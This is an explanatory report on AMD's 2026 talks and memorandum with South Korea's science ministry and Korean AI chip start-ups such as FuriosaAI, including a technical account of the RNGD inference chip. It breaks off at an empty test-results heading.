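# AMD's October 2026 talks with South Korean AI chipmakers

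## AMD, Nvidia and the chips that run AI

On 7 October 2026, Lisa Su, chair and chief executive of the American chip company AMD, met 13 South Korean AI infrastructure companies in Seoul to discuss running Korean AI chips alongside AMD's processors (Hyun, *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds*, 2026). She met SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, South Korea's two big memory chip makers, on the same day.

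AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) began in 1969 as a Silicon Valley start-up and had about 31,000 employees at the end of 2025. Many people know it for the chips in gaming PCs and consoles, but 64% of its revenue now comes from data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites and AI models (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). For data centers, AMD sells EPYC central processing units (CPUs) and Instinct graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once, and this parallel design suits AI too. AMD has also begun to sell Helios, a complete rack (a cabinet of servers) designed as one machine, with AMD's own GPUs, CPUs and network chips.

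Helios is very new. In its February 2026 annual report, *Form 10-K*, AMD said only that it had previewed the rack. The Korean journalist 권 reported in *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"* (2026) that Su told reporters in Seoul in October that shipments had begun. A month later, Meta was testing early systems, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*.

Nvidia leads the market for AI accelerators, chips that do AI calculations on behalf of a CPU, and AMD is the challenger. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, roughly ten times AMD's figure for the following quarter. Even in China, where export restrictions have held it back, Nvidia had 55% of the market for accelerator cards in 2025 against AMD's 4%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent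 of China's AI accelerator market*. Like AMD, Nvidia sells CPUs and rack-sized systems as well as GPUs.

AMD and Nvidia design their chips and pay foundries, or contract manufacturers, to make them. AMD's main foundry for high-performance processors is TSMC in Taiwan. Using foundries also lets small newcomers enter the business without building a factory, if they have a good design and enough money to pay for manufacturing.

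### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. A program feeds text to the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, usually on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. During inference, when someone uses the trained model, the weights stay fixed and the chips compute an answer to a prompt.

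A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference with every request. At a billion requests a day, saving a tenth of a cent on each is worth a million dollars a day. A specialised inference chip pays for itself once the total savings exceed the extra cost of developing it. That can happen quickly with hundreds of millions of users, provided the chip really does save money on each request, but it never happens with too few users.

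It is also easier to design a specialised chip for inference than for training, because a company that serves a finished model repeats nearly the same calculation all day. Researchers constantly change their training methods, so they want a chip that they can reprogram.

Large buyers have acted on this reasoning. Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon are spending more on chips of their own design, and Nvidia responded by shifting the focus of its 2026 developer conference towards inference, as TrendForce reported in *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026). Nvidia's range now includes a language processing unit, or LPU, an inference chip from the start-up Groq. Nvidia secured Groq's technology and key staff in a deal that the industry regards as effectively an acquisition, according to 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] 젠슨 황 이어 리사 수도 한국行…두 AI 거물이 찾는 것은*. Nvidia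 is the leading seller of GPUs, so its decision to add a specialised inference chip is strong evidence of demand for such chips.

Google and Amazon can put their own chips into their own data centers, so their example is weaker evidence that an independent start-up can find buyers. GPUs also remain a large business. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion of the $166.3 billion spent on servers worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). In *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025), TrendForce forecast that AI server shipments would grow by more than a fifth in 2026 and expected inference to increase orders for both GPUs and custom chips. Because the whole market is growing, specialised chips have an opening even if GPU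 sales do not fall.

### One chatbot request, chip by chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the message reaches the data center as encrypted network traffic. In many servers, the first processor to handle it is a data processing unit (DPU), which takes network and storage work off the CPU. The DPU directs traffic, handles encryption and keeps each customer's data separate. AMD sells DPUs under the name Pensando. A server can run without one, but the CPU then has to do this work, which leaves it less capacity for other tasks.

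The CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and the chatbot's ordinary software. It checks the user's account and splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. It then groups the request with other waiting requests and sends the batch to an accelerator.

To produce each token of the answer, the accelerator combines the model's weights with the numbers that represent the text so far, which takes billions of multiplications and additions. Most of these do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. A GPU does them on thousands of small arithmetic units that programmers can direct as they like. A neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed only for neural-network calculations and usually only for inference, can replace the GPU or share the work with it.

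The arithmetic units need a steady supply of weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. If the accelerator must read all of them to produce one token, an answer that appears at 20 tokens a second requires reading 1,400 gigabytes every second. Operators reduce the reading per token by serving many users together, since one pass through the weights can add a token to every user's answer. Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token. Even so, the arithmetic units can easily sit idle until data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is designed to reduce this delay. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the accelerator, with a very wide connection between the two.

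The answer's tokens then go back to the CPU, which turns them into text and sends it through the DPU to the user's screen.

CPUs do more work when a user gives an AI agent a task than when the user asks a question, because the agent's searches, file handling and program runs are ordinary computing. Su told analysts in the call that Kovar covered that cloud companies added a significant number of EPYC processors for agents in the third quarter of 2026. This gives AMD a reason to worry less about whose accelerator is in a server, since the server needs a CPU whether the accelerator is a GPU or an NPU.

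### What an NPU gains and gives up

A GPU's great advantage is that it can be programmed to do almost any calculation that splits into parallel parts. The same chip can train one model and then serve another, and it can run kinds of model invented after it went on sale. That flexibility took years of software work. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, runs on every GPU the company makes, and Nvidia supplies hundreds of specialised libraries to go with it. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open software.

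A GPU's flexibility takes extra silicon and electricity, because the chip has to fetch instructions, schedule thousands of parallel tasks and support kinds of arithmetic that a chatbot never uses. An NPU's designers know that their chip will mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so they can lay out fixed routes for the data and leave out much of the circuitry a GPU needs for other work. 권 (2026) writes in *리사 수 AMD CEO 7개월 만에 방한…韓 NPU·게이밍과 협력 확대* that GPUs handle large-scale training and general computing, while NPUs perform particular inference tasks with less power and at lower cost.

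Any given NPU may fall short of this goal. The saving depends on the model, the number of simultaneous users, and the compiler, the program that translates a model into steps the chip can carry out. If a new model includes an operation that the NPU or its compiler does not support, engineers have to find a way around it or pass that step to a CPU or GPU, and moving data between chips takes time and energy that can cancel the gain. Buyers also have to count engineers' wages, and a chip that halves the electricity bill is a poor bargain if a team must spend months adapting each new model to it. This is why, as 권 points out, South Korea's NPU companies need software that works smoothly with the CPUs and GPUs customers already own, as well as a faster chip.

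Heterogeneous computing means using several kinds of chip in one system and giving each the work that suits it, which can provide some of the NPU's savings without giving up the GPU's flexibility. Companies that sell AI services increasingly mix chips this way as demand for inference rises, according to *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center* (Nam, 2026). Every AI server is loosely heterogeneous already, since a GPU always works with a CPU, but AMD and the Korean companies want to combine two kinds of accelerator from different designers in the same system, which is more difficult. At an AMD event in November, South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the country should combine the strengths of CPUs, GPUs and NPUs because demand for inference and the cost of power are both climbing, as 권 reported in *리사 수 AMD 회장 "한국은 AI 핵심 파트너"…투자·협력 확대* (2026).

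AMD builds NPUs into its Ryzen AI laptop chips, but those NPUs handle small jobs for one person. AMD's annual report lists no NPUs among its data-center products, and the Korean designs could fill that gap.

### South Korea's two roles

South Korea matters to AMD first as a source of memory. Samsung and SK hynix lead the world memory market, and both supply the HBM for AMD's accelerators. AMD and SK hynix developed the first generation of HBM together, and it reached the market in 2015 on an AMD graphics card, as 권 and 황 recount in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]* (2026). Every Instinct GPU needs several stacks of HBM, so a shortage limits how many GPUs AMD can sell.

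South Korea also has several young companies that design NPUs for low-power inference, including FuriosaAI, DEEPX and Rebellions. AMD can offer them its customers around the world and the CPUs that an NPU has to work with. The Korean companies want to enter foreign markets, and access to those markets was one of the subjects they raised with Su, according to Hyun.

The two sides' interests only partly overlap. An NPU that handles some of a data center's inference may do work that an Instinct GPU would otherwise have done. AMD mentions smaller companies that sell accelerators of their own design in the competition section of its annual report. Cooperation makes sense for AMD if a Korean NPU helps it win a sale that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, but much less if the NPU merely replaces AMD's own GPUs in a sale AMD would have won anyway.

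The Seoul meeting did not lead to AMD buying any Korean NPUs. The talks followed from a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that AMD and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT signed in July 2026. An MOU is a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, and it usually does not commit anyone to buy or build anything. AMD has a firmer agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In October 2025 the two companies signed a purchase agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, a quantity expressed as electrical power, and specified which series of chips would supply the first gigawatt. Even under a sales contract, AMD warns its investors, customers may be able to revise or cancel some orders without penalty.

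## The Seoul talks of 7 October 2026 and the agreement behind them

AMD and the South Korean government had been talking for seven months before the October meeting. On 19 March 2026, during her first official visit to the country, Su met Lim Moon-young, then vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, and Ha Jung-woo, then the president's senior secretary for AI. They discussed an open AI ecosystem, in which customers can combine chips and software from many companies, and ways to spread AI to the country's regions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and AMD Discuss Cooperation for 'Top 3 AI Power' Leap* (2026). Ha is now a vice-chair of the committee, and Lim is a member of parliament who wants AMD to put its research center in his home city of Gwangju.

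Officials and AMD then spent four months agreeing on what to work on together (박, 2026, *AMD, 국산 NPU 생태계 힘 보탠다...한국에 R&D센터 설립*).

### The July memorandum

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister and a deputy prime minister, signed the MOU with Su on 23 July 2026 in San Francisco, where AMD was holding its Advancing AI 2026 event. The ministry announced it on 27 July. Nam and MLex's *South Korea, AMD agree to cooperate on heterogeneous AI computing infrastructure* (2026), a summary of the ministry's official statement, both give 23 July as the signing date.

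Some photo captions give 24 July instead, probably because of the time difference. San Francisco is 16 hours behind Seoul in summer, so a ceremony held there after 8 a.m. on 23 July took place on 24 July in Seoul. The San Francisco AI Summit, which President Lee Jae Myung attended, was also on 24 July, and Korean reports often link the MOU to it. One caption, in 권 (2026), *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축"*, gives 29 July, which must be a mistake because newspapers had already reported the signing on 27 July.

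The main undertaking is to build and test a heterogeneous system in South Korea that links AMD's CPUs and GPUs with Korean NPUs. The ministry wants this to become a reference model, a working installation that suppliers can show to other buyers. Young chip companies badly need one because data-center operators take a risk when they buy an accelerator that nobody else runs on a large scale, and a chip company cannot prove itself at that scale until somebody buys. The ministry hopes a successful reference model will let Korean AI chips enter the global supply chain.

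The ministry also wants other Korean suppliers to take part. 박 lists makers of memory, DPUs, servers and network equipment, along with companies that work on Compute Express Link (CXL), an open standard for connecting processors to memory and other devices. 박 also lists developers of orchestration software, which assigns jobs to the chips in a data center.

AMD's best-known commitment is the AI Center of Excellence. Korean companies, universities and research institutes would use AMD's computers and work with its engineers there to write software for AI chips, test new computing technology, and do joint research. AMD said in its statement on the partnership that it expects the center to support its global development of AI software. So AMD can benefit from the center even if no Korean NPU is ever sold, since more programmers working on ROCm would help it compete with Nvidia's CUDA.

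The rest of the MOU concerns research and training. AMD plans to provide CPUs, GPUs, software and specialist staff to the National AI for Science Research Center, and to support courses, research and computing time at universities. The two sides also want to work together on physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. In its statement, AMD also proposes a "sovereign AI space" where Korean developers could publish models, datasets and applications optimized for its hardware. Sovereign AI usually means AI that a country can build and run under its own control. Tuning models for one American company's chips is somewhat at odds with that aim, although the space would give Korean developers a wider audience.

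The ministry and AMD differ in how firmly they describe these plans. According to 박's account of the ministry's announcement, the two sides will pursue building and testing the mixed system. AMD wrote that they "will explore" such a system, as well as science research, physical AI and the model library. It was firmer about the center, which it "plans to establish", but wrote that it and the ministry still had to define the individual programs' scope, location and operating models.

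Neither account of the MOU contains a budget, a number of chips, a completion date or a commitment to buy Korean NPUs. It is unclear whether AMD will donate, lend or sell the computing power it offers researchers, which greatly affects what the offer is worth. There is also no test that the mixed system must pass. Without an agreed measure, such as the cost or electricity per million tokens compared with an all-GPU system, either side could call almost any working installation a success.

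For comparison, Korean and foreign companies concluded six agreements, none involving AMD, at the San Francisco summit the following day. The ministry valued the chip supply and production in these agreements at $950 billion, and they also included cooperation on 5 gigawatts of data centers, as 서 (2026) reported in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*. Samsung and Broadcom, an American chip company, valued five years of memory supply and chip manufacturing at $200 billion. Such totals can shrink before any money is paid, but they show the public how large a deal the companies intend.

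### AMD's plan of 20 August

Four weeks after the signing, the ministry brought AMD's Korean subsidiary together with local AI companies at a business center in Seoul. FuriosaAI spoke about trends in open AI infrastructure, and AMD Korea presented its plan for carrying out the MOU. MangoBoost, which makes DPUs, and Moreh, which writes AI software, described work they were already doing with AMD, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Partners with AMD to Build AI Computing Ecosystem... Fostering Korean NPUs*. AMD Korea also donated an AI Halo computer to KAIST, a science and technology university.

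The plan is to develop and test the mixed design in South Korea, then promote it abroad. AMD Korea called this a "diamond strategy", in which the ministry, AMD, the NPU developers and companies that specialize in combining different chips work together. Public research institutes would run the first tests. If those went well, AMD and its partners would take the design to other countries and eventually try to make it a standard architecture, according to Money Today's *AMD to Establish First AI Technology Center in Asia in South Korea* (2026).

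Starting with public institutes makes sense because, unlike a bank or a chatbot company, they can tolerate a system that breaks down or needs constant attention. But commercial buyers will want to know how the system performs under heavy traffic from paying customers, and tests at a research institute may not show that. The partners will need at least one commercial installation before the design has much chance abroad.

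AMD Korea also filled in some of what the MOU had left blank:

- **The research center.** AMD would open it by the end of 2026, as its first such center in Asia. It would begin with resident engineers and project managers, and add staff by the end of 2027. AMD had not chosen a location.
- **Computing power.** Until AMD installs its own machines in South Korea, researchers would use its GPUs as a service, which means that they would reach them over a network.
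- **A Helios rack.** AMD would place one set in South Korea in 2027 "once conditions are met".
- **Science research.** During 2026, AMD and institutes such as the National AI for Science Research Center would check how well AMD's GPUs and ROCm work for them. Support for national science projects would follow in 2027.
- **Oversight.** A senior vice president from AMD's headquarters and representatives of the ministry would chair a joint committee. It would meet online in late September and in person in November.

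This was much more specific than the July announcement, but the Helios promise is weaker than it looks. Money Today does not explain the conditions, and *배경훈 부총리 "특정 외산 GPU만으로 안돼"…AMD·퓨리오사AI '反앤비디아 진영' 구축(종합)* (서, 2026) reported only that AMD would consider placing Helios in the country. A single rack would let engineers learn how Korean chips work alongside AMD's newest system, but it would be too small to serve the public and is tiny next to the gigawatts of GPUs in AMD's agreement with OpenAI.

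Moon Kyung-seon, an executive at AMD Korea, told the meeting that AMD had never adopted a policy of developing and testing mixed systems with the NPUs of a particular country other than the United States. Moon called the MOU the first case of its kind in the world. People outside AMD cannot easily check this. The claim is fairly narrow, because it concerns an arrangement with a national government that covers that country's NPUs as a group. Engineers had combined different accelerators before, and FuriosaAI's chief technology officer, Kim Han-joon, said at the same meeting that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use chips from several vendors.

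The Korean companies also had requests, mostly for the government. Some asked it to set up national test beds so they could try out their technology without first building a data center. Others wanted more investment in future AI chips and wider use of open interfaces, international standards and open-source software. Participants also stressed that the MOU would produce results only if the two sides chose joint projects and followed them up without delay. According to 정 (2026), in *국산 NPU업계 "개방형 AI 인프라 생태계 구축해야"*, the ministry reported broad agreement that the country should move away from infrastructure built around GPUs, which is unsurprising because the Korean companies sell alternatives to them.

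### The case against a single supplier

At the August meeting, Bae argued against relying on one foreign supplier of GPUs, such as Nvidia, and said that building an AI data center takes more than filling racks with GPUs. AI services now do many different kinds of work, Bae said, so an efficient data center has to combine CPUs, GPUs, NPUs, DPUs and memory. Bae promised more support for testing complete systems, so that Korean NPUs could soon have a record of successful use in real data centers.

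The government also has a security argument. 권 (2026) explains in *리사 수 CEO "韓 AI 협력, NPU 등 생태계 전반으로 확대"* that if the country does too much of its AI computing on one company's GPUs, it will struggle to respond when a crisis interrupts the supply. Kim of FuriosaAI made the commercial version of this argument, saying that a buyer tied to one vendor loses its choice of supply and its power to negotiate on price. FuriosaAI gains if buyers agree, but the reasoning holds for most purchases. A second supplier can be useful even to a customer that buys little from it, because the first supplier knows that the customer could leave.

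AMD can solve only part of this problem. Its GPUs are foreign too, and a war or blockade in Taiwan would cut off AMD's chips along with those of TSMC's other customers. Buying from AMD protects South Korea against high prices, long waiting lists or a change of policy at Nvidia, which are real but narrower risks. To be independent of foreign chip companies, the country would need NPUs that can take over a substantial share of the work, and the software to run them.

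The argument therefore depends on how good the Korean chips are. Ha Jung-woo acknowledged this at an AI policy event on 6 October, the day before Su's meetings. He said that Nvidia had a near-monopoly and that AI agents were making inference expensive because they use so many tokens. Korean NPUs would get their chance, he said, if they achieved competitive prices and power efficiency.

### The day of the talks

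News of Su's second visit of the year came out on 30 September. Industry sources expected her to meet the heads of Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Mobilint on 8 October, and thought she would also see Bae, according to The Korea Times' *AMD chief to visit Korea next month* (2026). The organizers moved the event forward by a day because of Su's schedule, as 이 (2026) reported in *리사 수 AMD 회장 "'한국 AI 연구센터' 연내 설립…연구원 수백명 채용"*. When AMD confirmed the trip on 5 October, it announced a gaming event and a press session for the 7th, according to The Korea Herald's *AMD CEO to visit S. Korea this week for partnerships* (2026). Su spent less than 24 hours in the country, so she had no time for a meeting on the 8th.

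Su landed late on 6 October. The next morning, at the Four Seasons Hotel in central Seoul, she met Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science and ICT, and then joined a roundtable with the Korean companies. She then met SK hynix. In the afternoon she appeared at AMD Gamer Day, an event for Korean gamers at the Dragon City hotel, and took questions from reporters there from 3:20. At about five she went to Samsung's offices for another meeting, and she flew home that night. Most of this timetable comes from 권.

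Ryu and Su reviewed each of the July undertakings. They agreed to keep the end-of-year date for the research center and to go ahead with training for graduate students in AI. They also discussed the mixed system, which they want to test in South Korea and then turn into a reference model for use abroad. The ministry described the meeting as an interim review, and most of the agenda came directly from the MOU.

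At the press session, Su called semiconductors a "team sport" and said South Korea suited AI partnerships because it has memory makers, universities, start-ups and large multinationals in one place. Su praised the start-ups for working on hardware and software together. AMD already works with MangoBoost and Upstage, which develops language models, and Su said some of the other start-ups, without naming them, wanted to work more closely with AMD. Much of the session was about memory supply, which also took up the meetings with Samsung and SK hynix.

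### The 13 companies and their requests

이 counted 14 companies at the roundtable. Hyun and 권 each name the same 13, so 13 is the better figure. They cover most of what goes into an AI data center:

| Type | Companies |
|---|---|
| Chips for AI inference | FuriosaAI, DEEPX, Mobilint, HyperAccel |
| DPUs and networking | MangoBoost |
| Memory and storage | Panmnesia (CXL connections), Dnotitia (data search for AI), FADU (controllers for solid-state drives) |
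| Software | Moreh (running AI on large groups of GPUs), Nota AI (making models smaller), Lablup (sharing out chips among users) |
| Cloud services | Elice Group |
| AI models | Upstage |

Early reports focused on the NPU companies, but the final list was much broader. Only four of the 13 companies design chips that could compete with AMD's GPUs. The other nine sell products that work with GPUs or run on them, so AMD can help them without creating a rival. For instance, if Moreh makes AI models run faster on AMD's hardware, AMD has a better product to sell. AMD may well find it easier to work with these nine than with the NPU designers, even though NPUs are the government's main reason for the partnership.

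The companies raised three main subjects with Su. They wanted to connect Korean AI chips to AMD's CPUs and GPUs and to take part in open software projects such as ROCm. The chip designers also wanted AMD's help in reaching customers abroad.

AMD could easily agree to the software request, because ROCm is already open and benefits from outside contributors. Connecting the chips is harder, because engineers from both companies would have to work together for months and AMD would have to support the result for as long as customers use it. Help with foreign sales is the most valuable of the three to a young company but the least certain, because AMD's sales staff would need a reason to offer customers another company's accelerator.

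Su said in general terms that AMD would help capable Korean firms connect with the global AI ecosystem. The ministry said it would review the companies' proposals and turn them into joint projects with AMD. Companies had pressed for this follow-up work in August, but the ministry set no date for choosing the projects.

One start-up did get a quick response from Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's computing and graphics business and had come to Seoul with Su. A participant told 권 that Huynh planned to see the company's work on making AI models run more efficiently the next day. Huynh confirmed his interest but did not name the company.

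### What AMD announced, and what it only discussed

AMD made two announcements on 7 October that went beyond the MOU's general aims. It said it would open the research center by the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers, and later that day it said it would work with MangoBoost to expand AI computing infrastructure in South Korea.

In August, AMD had already given the same deadline for opening the center. The plan to hire hundreds of researchers was new, but AMD did not say when it would hire them all. Under the August plan, a small group of engineers and project managers would arrive first, and the staff would grow until the end of 2027. The two statements are consistent if AMD opens a small office in December and recruits over the following year. The center will probably not have hundreds of people at work in January 2027.

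The MangoBoost announcement is harder to judge because Hyun's report gives no size, price or date for the expansion. But AMD and MangoBoost were already working together, so they had less to settle than AMD would with an NPU designer it had not worked with before.

Everything else remained under discussion. AMD did not agree to buy or resell a Korean chip, and did not promise technical support for any particular NPU. On 7 October the mixed system was still a plan, with no site or schedule. AMD announced both four weeks later, when it named FuriosaAI and MangoBoost as its partners in a test cluster for Seoul in spring 2027.

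Ryu said afterwards that the visit had taken the partnership a step further by bringing Korean companies face to face with Su. That is fair, since a start-up can spend years trying to get the attention of a company as large as AMD, and 13 of them spent a morning with its chief executive. But the step was modest. Ryu also called the meeting a "starting point", and neither the ministry nor AMD has claimed that it produced a contract.

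### The steering committee and the government's program

The ministry and AMD held the joint committee's meeting on 4 November at the Westin Seoul Parnas hotel, during the Seoul stop of AMD's Advancing AI tour. AMD Korea had promised in August that the committee would meet in November. Lee Do-kyu, who heads the ministry's ICT policy office, represented the government, and Keith Strier, senior vice president for global AI markets, represented AMD. The committee will meet regularly, according to *과기정통부, AMD와 AI 반도체 협력 본격화…운영위 정기 개최* (박, 2026).

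A standing committee is useful when an agreement has so few fixed terms. Officials can ask every few months why a promised machine has not arrived, and AMD can raise problems with permits or funding before they cause long delays. But the committee cannot make AMD deliver anything. If AMD decided it could earn more by selling its Helios racks elsewhere, the ministry could complain but would have no contract to enforce.

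Strier said at the tour event that AMD had promised in July to integrate Korean technology into its own and to bring its technology to South Korea. AMD is looking at how to connect Korean AI models, memory, servers and network equipment to its products, and Strier said more announcements would follow. He also introduced the first named project under the physical AI part of the MOU, a "Physical AI Behavioral Safety Challenge" that invites universities, research institutes and start-ups to develop robots that can predict people's movements and work safely beside them.

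On the same day, Ryu announced a government program to support complete Korean AI systems, whose name translates roughly as the K-AI Semiconductor Full-Stack Reference Support Program. Starting in 2027, the program will fund projects that connect Korean AI chips with models, software and finished services, 권 reported.

The program could address the shortage of first customers more directly than the MOU does. If the government pays a chip designer, a software company and a service provider to adapt a model to a Korean chip once, later buyers can use the result. It is also a government program, so it does not depend on AMD's decisions. Its effect will depend on its budget and on how many real services it moves to Korean chips, and Ryu's announcement covered neither.

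Subsidies of this kind may lead companies to build whatever wins the grant and abandon it when the money runs out. The ministry could guard against this by backing services that already have users and by publishing what each system costs to run. A Korean company would need those figures anyway to sell abroad.

### Where the research center will go

AMD had not yet opened the AI Center of Excellence when the committee met. In a video message to the November event, Su spoke of a new Korean center through which AMD would work with universities, start-ups and industry. The ministry and AMD were still discussing the center's setup, the computing infrastructure and the training programs, with eight weeks left before AMD's deadline.

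Gwangju, a southwestern city of about 1.4 million people, is seeking to host the center. According to 조 (2026), in *임문영 의원, AMD 수석부사장 만난다…광주 AI 연구센터 유치 주목*, Lim Moon-young wrote to Su on 7 October to propose it, and also met Su with Ha during the October visit. Under Lim's plan, AMD would do research and testing with Korean AI chip companies, the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, and AICA, a local agency that promotes the AI industry. Lim promised to seek policy support and money from the national government, and linked the center to a large semiconductor project planned for the area.

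AMD took the proposal seriously enough to arrange for Strier to visit Lim's office at the National Assembly on 3 November, the day before the committee met, to discuss possible AMD investment in chips, physical AI and data centers. Lim knows the subject and has dealt with AMD since March. Lim also has an interest in the outcome, as the representative of a Gwangju district.

Gwangju could offer AMD land, public money and a university partner. Its main disadvantage is that it is roughly 270 kilometers from Seoul, where AMD met the 13 companies and plans its first test cluster. Engineers trying to make two unfamiliar chips work together often need to be in the same room as the hardware. AMD could also split the work by opening a small office in Seoul first and a larger site in Gwangju later. The Seoul office would be the quickest way to keep the promise of a center by the end of 2026, because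 the August plan calls for only a few engineers and project managers at first, and they can use AMD's GPUs over a network.

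## The Korean AI chips on offer

Two of the four NPU companies at the roundtable, FuriosaAI and HyperAccel, design accelerators for data centers, where their chips could share inference work with AMD's Instinct GPUs. DEEPX and Mobilint focus on low-power chips for cameras, robots and small computers. These would work alongside the processors AMD sells for PCs and for embedded uses such as factory machines and medical scanners.

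AMD has the most immediate interest in FuriosaAI's chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"). 권 reported that, under the MOU the companies signed in November, RNGD will take over some of the GPUs' calculations in the Seoul test cluster. The chip is in mass production, and FuriosaAI's engineers have explained its design in two papers.

### How RNGD works

June Paik, who had worked at AMD and Samsung, co-founded FuriosaAI in 2017. RNGD, the company's second chip, does only inference and comes on a card that fits an ordinary server. TSMC makes the processor on a 5-nanometer process. Two stacks of HBM3 memory beside the processor hold 48 gigabytes and deliver 1.5 terabytes a second. HBM3 is two generations older than the HBM4 on AMD's newest Instinct GPUs.

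FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card* gives a thermal design power of 180 watts, against 700 watts for Nvidia's H100. Thermal design power is the heat a card's cooling must be able to remove, and it roughly indicates the card's maximum power draw. FuriosaAI first gave a figure of 150 watts, which its documentation for programmers still lists. A server with eight cards runs on about 3 kilowatts and needs only air cooling, according to 권 (2026), *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. Many existing data centers can therefore install such a server without new power lines or water pipes.

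At one byte per weight, a model with 32 billion weights fits on one card and leaves 16 gigabytes for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for each token so that the model does not have to recompute them. A model with 70 billion weights needs at least two cards.

FuriosaAI built the chip around an operation called tensor contraction. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions: a list has one, a table has two, and a stack of tables has three. To contract two tensors, a chip multiplies matching entries along a dimension that they share and adds up the products. In one common layer of a language model, for instance, the calculation is

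Y[b, l, f] = Σₑ X[b, l, e] × W[e, f]

Here X holds the input and W holds the weights. The number of requests in the batch is b, the number of tokens in each request is l, and the numbers of features that describe each token before and after the layer are e and f. The sum runs over e, the dimension that X and W share. Ordinary matrix multiplication is the simplest case, with two dimensions in each tensor.

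Most accelerators have circuits for multiplying matrices of a fixed size, so their software has to cut each tensor contraction into blocks that fit. *TCP* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing that size. Large blocks are hard to fill during inference because the tensors come in many shapes. A circuit built for 128 rows, for example, is seven-eighths empty when 16 users are each waiting for one token. Smaller blocks avoid this, but the chip can then use each number only a few times before fetching it again.

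A network between RNGD's small compute units, called slices, lets software join them into one large unit or run them as many small ones. The chip has eight processing elements, each with 64 slices plus a spare in case of a manufacturing defect. Each slice has its own SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, and works in three stages. A fetch unit reads numbers from the SRAM, an operation unit does the arithmetic, and a commit unit writes the result back in the layout the next step needs.

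Dot-product engines, eight to a slice, do most of the arithmetic. Each engine multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers per clock cycle and adds up the products. The whole chip can do 8 × 64 × 8 × 64, or 262,144, multiplications per cycle. At a billion cycles a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, that comes to about 524 trillion operations a second, close to the 512 trillion FuriosaAI advertises.

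### How reusing data saves power

Kim and colleagues illustrate the reuse of data with attention, the step in which a model works out which other tokens matter to each token. The chip compares a "query" vector for each token with a "key" vector for every token. In their example there are 256 tokens, and 16 slices share the work:

1. Each slice holds 16 of the 256 keys in small register files right beside its dot-product engines.
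2. A fetch unit reads one query from SRAM and sends it to all eight engines in the first slice. Each engine compares the query with a different key.
3. The slice feeds the same query to the engines again, this time with its other eight keys.
4. The network passes the query to the next slice, which repeats the process, and so on through all 16 slices.

The chip reads the query from SRAM once and uses it 256 times.

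This saves power because moving a number usually takes more energy than multiplying it, and the energy needed grows with distance. Reading from a register next to the arithmetic unit takes the least, reading from SRAM takes more, and reading from HBM, outside the processor, takes the most. RNGD's 256 megabytes of SRAM can also deliver data 256 times as fast as its HBM. If the results of one step fit in SRAM, the next step can use them immediately, without the chip writing them to HBM and reading them back.

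A GPU also has fast on-chip memory and reuses data, but much of its circuitry selects, while the program runs, which data to keep nearby and which task to do next. On RNGD, the compiler makes these selections beforehand. The hardware's timing is predictable, so the compiler can estimate the time and energy each possible order of work would need, then choose one. It also schedules data transfers to overlap with arithmetic. In one layer of Llama 2, for example, the chip loads a third of the weights while still calculating with the previous third.

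FuriosaAI's *Tensor Contraction Processor, architected in the shape of AI* places the design between GPUs, which it calls general but wasteful, and Google's TPUs, which it calls efficient but rigid. This is the company's description of its own product, and it omits a limit that rearranging the chip's slices cannot remove. When the chip serves a single user, it must read every weight from HBM for each token, and each read serves only that token. At 1.5 terabytes a second, one card can produce at most about 47 tokens a second for one user of a 32-gigabyte model.

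Very large models have to run on several cards, so they are also limited by the speed of the connection between cards. RNGD cards exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, at up to 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. NVIDIA lists 1,800 gigabytes a second, counted the same way, for NVLink, which connects its Blackwell GPUs. Using fewer bits per weight helps RNGD to some extent. K-EXAONE, a model from LG AI Research, has 236 billion weights, which take up 118 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on four cards. According to FuriosaAI's *K-EXAONE*, the rest of the calculation still uses 16-bit numbers, so the 4-bit weights save memory and bandwidth but do not make the arithmetic faster.

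### RNGD's test results

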